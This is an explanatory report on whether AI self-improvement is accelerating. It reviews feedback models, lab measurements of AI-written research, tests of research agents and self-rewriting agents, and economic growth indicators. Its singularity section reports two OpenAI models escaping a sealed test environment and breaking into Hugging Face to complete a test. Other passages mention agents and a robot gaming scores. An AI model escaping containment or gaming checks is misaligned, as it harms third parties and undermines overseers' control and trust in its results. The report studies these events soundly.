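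Growth can accelerate when fields speed each other up, even if it would slow in each field alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of progress by 0.7% in software and 0.4% in chips, and a 1% improvement in chips raises it by 0.7% in chips and 0.4% in software. With software alone, growth would slow because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each becomes 1.1% faster, so growth accelerates.

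In Cunningham and colleagues' version of this model, the software loop and the economic loops must add up to more than 1. They estimate the software loop at a little under 0.6, so the economic loops must contribute more than 0.4. Whether they do depends on how much output rises when AI improves, for which there is little direct evidence. In one survey they cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. An individual AI company can still have a strong loop because it can spend rising revenue on chips. This kind of loop is slower than software improvement because it requires building data centres, and local opposition stopped at least 20 such projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

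AI research might also accelerate with little effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most paid work requires. AI could become much better at writing efficient code, a verifiable task, but improve only slowly at running a business. Algorithms would then improve at an accelerating rate while economic growth stayed much the same. Growth might accelerate later if the narrow system made a discovery such as how to learn from far fewer examples.

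### Burtsev's reproduction number

These models ask whether progress as a whole accelerates. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what happens to one small improvement. If it leads to a larger improvement in the next generation of AI, and that to a larger one still, the process amplifies itself. Epidemiologists use the same idea when they count how many people each infected person infects. Burtsev's version of their number is

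R = χa/σ.

- *a* is how strongly better AI would raise the productivity of AI research if nothing went to waste.
- χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and release and reaches the next system.
- σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder.

If *a* is 3, σ is 2 and half of the gain survives, *R* is 0.5 × 3 / 2, or 0.75. An improvement then leads to about 0.75 times as much improvement in the next cycle, 0.56 in the second and 0.42 in the third, so its effect dies away. If the AI is just as helpful but the company wastes less of its help, so that 80% of the gain survives, *R* is 1.2 and the effect grows to 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73 over the same three cycles.

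A company could therefore cross the threshold without a more intelligent model, for instance by testing AI-written ideas faster. It could also keep people in the process, since a laboratory with many human reviewers can have a high χ if they work quickly. Even a fully autonomous system has a low χ if most of its ideas fail.

Fast progress doesn't prove that *R* is above 1. A company that spends twice as much on researchers and chips will make faster progress, but in Burtsev's model it will also reach the harder problems sooner. The feedback and the added difficulty speed up by the same factor, so *R* stays the same.

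Progress can be slow even when *R* is above 1. If *R* is only just above 1, improvements amplify so slowly that outsiders could mistake the result for ordinary growth. The length of a development cycle also limits the speed of progress. If *R* is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement takes at least about 1.9 years to double, however much the company spends.

Burtsev illustrates this with simulations that differ only in *a*. He sets the speed of progress without feedback so that AGI arrives in 24 years, in line with the LEAP experts' median date of 2050. He places AGI halfway to the limit of current methods and superintelligence four-fifths of the way.

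| Strength of feedback, a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, *R* never comes close to 1, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the third, *R* rises only slightly above 1 and drops back before AGI, yet feedback almost halves the wait for AGI. No one has measured *a*, χ or σ, and Burtsev chose values that would produce different kinds of outcome, so the dates are not forecasts.

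### How an explosion can end

In the simulations, σ rises from 2 at the start to 4 halfway to the limit and 10 four-fifths of the way there. If *a* is 3, *R* starts at 0.75, rises to 1.06 as more of each gain survives, and falls back to about 0.75 by the time AGI arrives. The explosion ends because the easy discoveries run out, but the progress made during it remains. A new kind of AI could raise the limit and start another explosion, so there might be several, with slower periods between them.

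According to Cunningham and colleagues, a "growth spurt" can also end because AI can improve only part of the process. If training a model has two equally expensive steps and AI is good at improving only one, making that step free cuts the total cost by only half. Progress would look explosive while the cost was falling, then stop until AI learned to improve the other step. Steps whose results are easy to check will probably improve first.

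Several companies can also produce an explosion together, even if each has an *R* below 1 on its own. If they use each other's discoveries, *R* for the group can be above 1, just as it can for software and chips combined. In one of Burtsev's simulations, laboratories that shared their advances put in 20% less research effort than secretive ones, but went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years rather than 6.1. Measuring *R* inside a single company could therefore miss an explosion across the industry.

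Researchers cannot infer *R* from a rising benchmark score either, because more spending can produce the same curve. Burtsev recommends measuring how much each gain in AI's research ability adds to later research, how much of that reaches the next model, and how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

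## Measurements of AI doing AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research work AI now does. Outside researchers have tested AI agents on real research questions, and several teams have built agents that rewrite their own code. Most of these measurements show how much AI helps people do research. Models of an intelligence explosion depend on whether better AI makes the next improvement easier to find, which very few of the measurements show.

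### How much code Claude writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. Some of the extra code does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, since it would probably never have assigned anyone to make them.

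Employees' own estimates are lower. In a March poll, 130 people in Anthropic's research teams compared working with Claude Mythos Preview to working without any AI, and their median answer was a fourfold speed-up. The company suspects that this is also too high, partly because METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up coding would not apply to research as a whole, because the steps that AI has not sped up limit the overall pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already reached this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

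### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic runs the same test on each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

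The size of the speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code was, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started with the same code, and it shows a very large gain in eleven months. But this is one of the easiest tasks in AI research to verify, because a clock measures the speed and a program checks the results.

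In a second experiment, which left more to the agents, Anthropic asked them how a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

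### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed several Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

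This does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. On another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The judge also knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have had problems too. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge.

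Claude's success rate on the tasks that Anthropic classes as most open-ended reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These results were also scored by another copy of Claude. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. The engineer could not describe the solution in advance, but everyone could tell when the crashes stopped, whereas there is no such signal for whether a researcher has chosen the right thing to study next.

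### OpenAI's count of agent time

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as more than three days of "research output", but OpenAI did not measure output, and eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end count the same as eight hours that lead to a discovery.

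The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day on agents, while those at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power by then.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. That could mean that agents plan badly, or only that researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

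On this basis, OpenAI says it has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI and Anthropic measured themselves, using internal data that outsiders cannot check, and chose which results to publish. Both also say that people still set the direction. OpenAI says that people decide its priorities and which ideas to pursue, and Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals. These statements may well be true, but both companies want to assure the public that people are in control.

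In an outside assessment of Anthropic, METR's main estimate is that AI capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI's own research work is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR (2026) had explained in July that such estimates are hard to make because they require separating AI's contribution from those of human researchers and additional computing power, and because the acceleration becomes visible only once a finished model has the new abilities. Doubling the pace of progress is a large effect, but it does not establish that progress will keep accelerating, because a very good tool could also double the pace once without increasing it further.

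### Shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could handle a whole research project. In a method they call shadow evaluation, the researchers gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to review the result as if it were a submission to a leading conference. Because the paper was not public, the agent could not look up the answer or remember it from training. The reviewers had already spent months on the question, so they could judge the work in more detail than an ordinary reviewer.

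They used two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences:

- The first asked whether researchers can describe the "persona" of a language model as a position in a space of traits, and control it by changing the model's weights.
- The second asked for an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm had to work without knowing the correct predictions.

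The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in a harness called OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 of model credits. It had separate credits for graphics chips, its own virtual computer and web access. It could start helper agents and send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

The human reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the one on the alarm got a 1. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

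The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty chip set-ups and surveyed the existing research. They did not get stuck in errors they could not fix, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected this. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

The trouble came when those first ideas failed. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

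1. The agents misjudged what a good paper requires. They tested ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and presented the weak results as findings. After a few signals had failed, the agent working on the alarm concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".
2. They responded to criticism without creativity. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human ones, but the agents mostly added caveats and made their claims narrower.
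3. They did not back out of dead ends. The agent working on the alarm gave up on six approaches within fourteen hours. It then spent the rest of its time on a paper about the failure.
4. They managed time and money badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
5. They lost track of their instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

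The agents did not cheat. They started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence went the other way.

The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults, so a developer might use such reviewers to train better research agents. Their reviews would provide a signal of success, which open-ended work usually lacks. But this experiment does not show that the AI reviewers were reliable, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

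### A second model, and the limits of two papers

To check whether the fault lay with one model or harness, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. This agent had the same $3,000 budget but mismanaged it in a different way, spending it all in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. Unlike the first agent, it found and used a real dataset that had changed over time. Its experiments were still too small, and it did not come up with anything new.

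Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team is also known for the view that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. They disclose this, and have released the reviews and most of the material so that others can check their judgement. A bug in OpenClaw also reset the agents' sessions fourteen times in one run and five in the other, losing some of the context each time.

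The agents also had only six days to do work that had taken the authors months, and they had to submit a paper whether or not they had found anything. A human researcher might also have failed under those conditions, but nobody tested this. The result shows that these agents could not do conference-level research alone, but not whether they were worse than a person given the same six days.

It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that ideas as significant as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at much of that work. Kirgis and colleagues accept that open-ended research may not be essential to faster progress.

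Stronger models might do better. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They planned a larger round of tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

A larger test in other sciences was no more encouraging. *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), a benchmark of 15 open problems from fields such as quantum computing and materials science, reports that nine agents produced 135 papers and that none met all three of its conditions. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, and 21 passed the first stage, which checks, for example, whether the reported numbers match the recorded results. The grading is strict, because a paper fails a stage if it misses any criterion that counts. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*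 (2026) reports somewhat better results from a machine-learning project on finding relevant telecom support tickets, but the agents often needed human "babysitting".

### An agent that improves its own code

Other researchers have tried to build the loop itself on a small scale. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of a research agent. They work for Weco AI, the company that makes it. AIDE² has two loops, one inside the other:

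1. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code, a score to improve and a fixed budget. It tries changes until the money runs out and hands in its best solution. The system then grades that solution on data the agent has not seen.
2. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the grades and proposes a change to the research agent's own code. If the changed agent gets a better average grade, it replaces the old one.

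AIDE² rewrites a research agent's harness but leaves the language models inside it unchanged. In eight days, it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject that had not come up during the run.

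The changes were sensible. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt, while the final version pursued several strategies at once. The final version also worked from short summaries instead of its full history, which made its typical prompts up to about fifty times shorter. One grading script crashed whenever a single test failed, and the system fixed the bug instead of exploiting it. The agent also became less likely to find tricks that raised its score without doing the real job, with the rate falling from 55% to 32% on a separate set of programming tasks.

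This is a clear improvement in the research agent, but the outer-loop agent that proposed the rewrites was built by Weco's engineers and stayed the same throughout the run. For the process to be self-reinforcing, the improved agent has to be better at making further improvements. Srikanth and colleagues checked this with an "ignition test", in which they put the best agent from the first half of the run in the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent, giving both the same agent to improve. After three runs each, the average grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. They call the result inconclusive because three runs are too few to detect a modest difference.

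### What a better agent does not prove

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026) examines 114 studies of self-improving AI, including AIDE². Ninety of them describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. The paper distinguishes claims about the product, such as "the final agent is better", from claims about the process that made it, and counts how many of the 90 studies ran the right experiment for each kind of claim.

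| Claim | Experiment that tests it | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Test it on tasks that played no part in choosing it | 54 of 90 |
| Gains build up over the rounds | Run such tests along the way, not only at the end | 27 of the 45 that claim it |
| The loop works reliably | Run the whole loop at least twice and test each result | 20 of 90 |
| The improver has become better | Give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget | 4 of the 26 that claim it |

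Accepted changes are weak evidence even for the first claim. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes that make no difference, and scores vary by chance. The first change has a one in two chance of beating the original, the second a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

AIDE² accepted seven changes in its main run, and two and four in two further runs, an average of 4.3 per run. The number of accepted changes is therefore almost no evidence of whether AIDE² works. The outside benchmarks are much better evidence, because AIDE² did not use them to decide which changes to keep.

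A score can also rise without progress toward the real goal. In a robotics study that Chen and colleagues describe, the system ran for 123 rounds and accepted only changes that passed several tests, but the robot never completed its task. The robot had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that counted as reaching the target.

The last row of the table is the important one for recursion. In an ordinary run, the system and its improver change together. If an early improver adds 0.1 to the score and a later one adds 0.8, the later one may be better, or it may only have started from a system that was easier to improve. Gains can also shrink near the top of the scale even as the improver gets better. More rounds of the same run cannot separate these explanations. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also points out that being able to edit an improver does not necessarily make it better.

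*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) is one of the four studies with the right comparison. It made two copies of one system and had the original improver work on one and a rewritten improver on the other, with the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points on average, and the rewritten one added 7.2. This is evidence that the improver had become better, though it comes from one system under one budget. In longer runs, the rewritten improver also plateaued, but later and at a higher level. In another of the four studies, the rewritten improver helped when it used GPT-4 but not when it used two other models.

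Chen and colleagues' counts are approximate. An AI assistant did most of the classifying, and on a sample of 30 studies it agreed with the final human-checked answers only 81% of the time. It also credited too many studies with testing the product on properly separate tasks. In that sample, 45% of the studies that call their systems recursive self-improvement had done so, compared with 60% in the full count. The search covered only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or something close to it. A system may also improve itself even if its study did not run the experiment needed to show it.

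### What would show a self-sustaining loop

A self-sustaining loop keeps accelerating without more people or chips, but it does not have to be fully automated. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI development that needs no human intervention, which is a separate condition.

A convincing measurement would combine two experiments, both with fixed amounts of human work and computing power:

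1. Keep several generations of an AI researcher. Give each the same starting model, and let it build a successor. Test the successors on tasks that nobody used during development. If later generations build better successors, the AI is becoming a better researcher.
2. Let the newest generation always work on the newest model. If each equal step in ability takes less time than the one before, AI is improving faster than the remaining problems are getting harder. As a control, run the same process with a researcher that never changes. If that speeds up just as much, the problems were simply getting easier.

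The first experiment is not enough on its own, as the plateau in *MetaRSI / RSI2* shows. The second experiment checks from the outside whether progress has passed Burtsev's threshold, beyond which each improvement leads to a larger one. Both experiments would need many repetitions, because a few lucky runs can look like acceleration.

Nobody has published such a measurement for a leading company's models, and cost is a serious obstacle. Srikanth and colleagues found it too expensive to settle the question even for a small system whose language models never changed. Small experiments are cheaper, but their results may not hold at larger scale, as Anthropic found with its agents' work on supervision. A company could start by giving an older and a newer model the same set of its past research problems and the same computing budget, and recording every hour of human help. The comparison would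 show how much the newer model adds to research, which can't be measured by counting lines of code or agent-workdays.

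## Whether a singularity has begun

Several leaders of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had begun or was close. Elon Musk has said since January that it has begun, according to the August Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Demis Hassabis described people as "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that most of the change is still to come. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the word and talks about "the AI exponential".

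Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). But on 6 December of the same year, he told another podcast that "we are on the eve of the singularity". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that Altman also called for AI companies to agree on limits to how fast AI can improve itself.

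The July statements came just after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find material that would help them complete the test. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances that included the break-in. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed. He pointed out that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. The break-in is good evidence that AI can hack, but it provides little evidence on whether AI is building better AI.

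### Altman's gradual singularity

Altman seems to have moved the singularity from the present into the future, but his June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, suggests why he may not see a contradiction. The post says that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". A black hole's event horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing can return, and the singularity lies further in, so someone can be past the horizon and still on the eve of the singularity. The July remark fits only if the singularity is a long process without a clear start, which is how the post describes it: "the singularity happens bit by bit".

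The post's main evidence was that AI already helped researchers build better AI. Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and granted that it was not the same as an AI system updating its own code without help. He also described two slower loops: AI's earnings pay for more data centres, and robots eventually build other robots. He thought living through this would feel manageable, because progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

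An exponential curve looks the same from every point on it. Something that doubles every year is always twice as large as it was a year earlier and half as large as it will be a year later. No date stands out as the beginning, so someone could have announced a gradual singularity in 1990 with as much justification as in 2026.

To make the claim testable, Altman would have to specify how fast progress must be. He comes close in the post when he imagines doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". That would be at least a tenfold speed-up, far more than METR's estimate of about twofold at Anthropic. He also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that "can figure out novel insights". The year's mathematical results have confirmed that prediction, but a machine can make discoveries without starting an intelligence explosion.

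Altman's December interview suggests that he does not think an intelligence explosion is under way. He was not highly confident that "we push the button on full RSI and nothing goes wrong", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He wants limits in place before full RSI begins, so he must think it has not begun yet.

### Three objections from Sydney

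Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology and business, rejected Altman's July claim within a week. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they argue that a singularity needs machines that exceed human intelligence and improve themselves, and that today's systems do neither.

Skeptics first point out, correctly, that a language model's weights stay fixed after training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the experience. But an intelligence explosion does not require a machine to change itself. In Good's version, each machine designs a better successor, just as an engineer can, without becoming any faster at thinking, design a faster chip for the next engineer to use.

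A model with fixed weights can still learn some things. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released five weeks after Riemer and Peter wrote, learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 this way. It loses what it learns unless someone saves its notes.

AI can also improve the software around a model, as Riemer and Peter acknowledge. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) cited the Darwin Gödel Machine in support of Altman's post when the post appeared. Like the later AIDE², this system rewrote an agent's program but left the language model inside it unchanged. Over 80 generations, its score on a set of programming problems rose from 20% to 50%, and the improvements still helped when the researchers switched language models.

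Riemer and Peter's second objection is that people start every training run and supply every goal. Axios adds that people also check the results and run the computing infrastructure. How much this matters depends on how much work they do. If a person only has to approve each run, the loop can go almost as fast as it would alone, but if people spend months choosing what to study and working out which results are real, they limit its speed however fast the AI becomes. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to the second case, since their researchers still choose the direction of the research.

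AI's need for humans to set its goals is more relevant to control. A system that acts only when prompted is easier to stop than one that acts on its own, though the Hugging Face break-in shows that a prompted system can still do things nobody wanted.

Finally, Riemer and Peter deny that humans and machines are climbing "a single ladder". AI is far better than people at some tasks and very bad at others that any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. This is a good reply to the claim that machines have overtaken people in general, but a weaker one to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers showed that this idea does not depend on a single scale of intelligence, and a machine could design its successor even if it were very bad at other tasks, such as tying shoelaces.

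### A loop through the whole company

All three objections are about a single model, but the loop may run through a whole company. The company's models write code and run experiments, its researchers choose which results to use in training a better model, and that model then does more of the work. Every model in this loop has fixed weights, and people start every run, but the company as a whole is using AI to build better AI.

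By that standard, though, recursive self-improvement began decades ago, when engineers started using computers to design faster computers, and no intelligence explosion followed. An explosion also requires the loop to keep accelerating without extra people or chips, and Cunningham and colleagues concluded that it probably does not do so yet. Riemer and Peter's conclusion may therefore be right, even though their argument about fixed weights doesn't support it.

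### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economic statistics offer another way to look for a singularity, and they do not depend on what AI companies choose to publish. The economist William Nordhaus devised a set of tests for this. His *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), a draft of a paper published in 2021, defines an economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year.

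He argues that better computers are not enough to cause one, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. Consumers may love their iPhones, he writes, but "they cannot eat the electronic output". In his model, output grows at the rate

g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L).

Here g means a yearly growth rate. *Y* is output, *K* is the amount of capital, *A* is how productive the capital is, and *L* is labour. The weight α is capital's share of income. While α is well below 1, slow growth in labour limits economic growth.

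If capital can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1), α rises towards 1 as capital becomes more productive. Output then depends only on *A* times *K*, not on labour. Suppose *A* grows by 10% a year and people invest enough for *K* to grow by 5%, so output grows by 15%. About seven years later *A* has doubled, so investing the same share of output makes *K* grow by 10%, and output grows by 20%. After another seven years, *K* grows by 20% and output by 30%. If the elasticity is below 1, α falls towards 0 instead, and improvements in computing eventually make almost no difference to growth.

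This kind of singularity does not need an intelligence explosion. *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes. Easy substitution between capital and labour may not be necessary either. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the economy accumulates data that make capital more productive, and growth can run away even if the two start out as poor substitutes.

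Nordhaus looked for six signs in US data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since kept three of them, dropped three and added others. The right-hand column gives the lab's July 2026 ratings, from its *Tracking the economic singularity*.

| Sign of a coming singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's update |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
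| Productivity growth speeds up | Failed | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Failed | Dropped because it could move either way |
| Computers and software become a larger share of all capital | Passed, but over 100 years away | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Productivity outside the computer industry speeds up because official figures miss improvements in computing | Failed | Dropped as too hard to measure |

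Nordhaus estimated dates for a singularity by extending economic trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of all income. Capital's share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, which would take it to 80% around 2100. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

In July, the lab rated two of the twelve indicators in Stanford's tracker as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". An indicator can earn a strong rating just by continuing an old trend. The lab simulates how each indicator might have moved if its earlier trend had stopped in 2010, and rates the evidence as strong if the real figure is higher than 95% of the simulations. It does this on purpose, because it counts persistence as evidence. It notes that both strong indicators are continuing their historical trends, which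 began long before ChatGPT. The indicators that a singularity would affect most directly, growth in output and in productivity, were all neutral.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab changed its rating of one indicator, real interest rates, from neutral in its previous edition to mild evidence in July. Spending on data centres may explain part of the rise in rates.

### The US economy in the third quarter of 2026

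The latest US figures look more dramatic than the July ratings. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth the economy would have if it kept the same pace for a year, so output actually grew about 1.1% over the three months. Quarterly rates swing widely. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows 0.1% for the first quarter of 2025, 4% for the second and 0.2% for the fourth.

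Productivity, or output per hour, rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the increase over the full year at 2.4%. Since late 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average of 2.2% since 1947.

Some economists had seen a turning point earlier. In February, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible. He estimated that US productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Forecasts at the time put growth in the last quarter of that year at 3.7%, but Brown's chart later showed 0.2%. If Brynjolfsson's estimate relied on those forecasts, it was too high.

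Workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, and capital received the other 47.3%. If capital's share keeps rising at the pace Nordhaus measured, it will reach 80% in the 2090s. The record low is roughly in line with the slow trend he measured.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own institute, describes what a rapid transformation could look like. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, economic growth reaches 15% a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. That share drops by nearly four percentage points a year, about eight times as fast as Nordhaus's trend. Nothing in the current figures resembles this, though the scenario reaches those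 levels only at the end of the decade.

### Why cheap AI is not enough

The most extreme economic figure is the fall in the price of AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, reaching 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

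Computing has been getting cheaper for decades without transforming growth. Nordhaus reports that the cost of a standard calculation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, while productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and later slowed. A 13-fold fall is much steeper, but its effect on the economy depends on how much people use the cheaper product. If the price falls 13-fold and people use 13 times as much, they spend the same amount. AI takes up a larger share of the economy only if use grows faster than the price falls.

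Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, notes that for decades falling prices and growing use have roughly balanced, so information technology's share of the economy has stayed about the same. He thinks AI may transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely unaffected, but says no one can be sure. The rising revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that use of AI is currently growing faster than prices are falling.

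### What economic statistics could miss

An intelligence explosion could begin without showing up in any of these national figures, because it would start inside a few companies. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year, roughly 0.3% of US output. If that revenue doubled every year, it would add about 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first year, too little to distinguish from the usual quarterly swings, and almost 5 points in the fifth, which would be obvious. The calculation is rough because some of their customers are abroad and part of the revenue pays for other companies' products. It suggests that the start of an explosion could go unnoticed in national statistics for a few years, but not for decades.

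The rest of the economy also takes time to adopt a new technology. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, explains that a technology usually gets better and cheaper first, then companies invest in it and adopt it, and national productivity rises only after that. The note places the US in the "buildout phase". By mid-2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, people were using generative AI in 5.7% of working hours. Even if they got a quarter more done in those hours, total output per hour would rise by only 1.4%, spread over the years they took to adopt AI. The share of hours is probably higher now.

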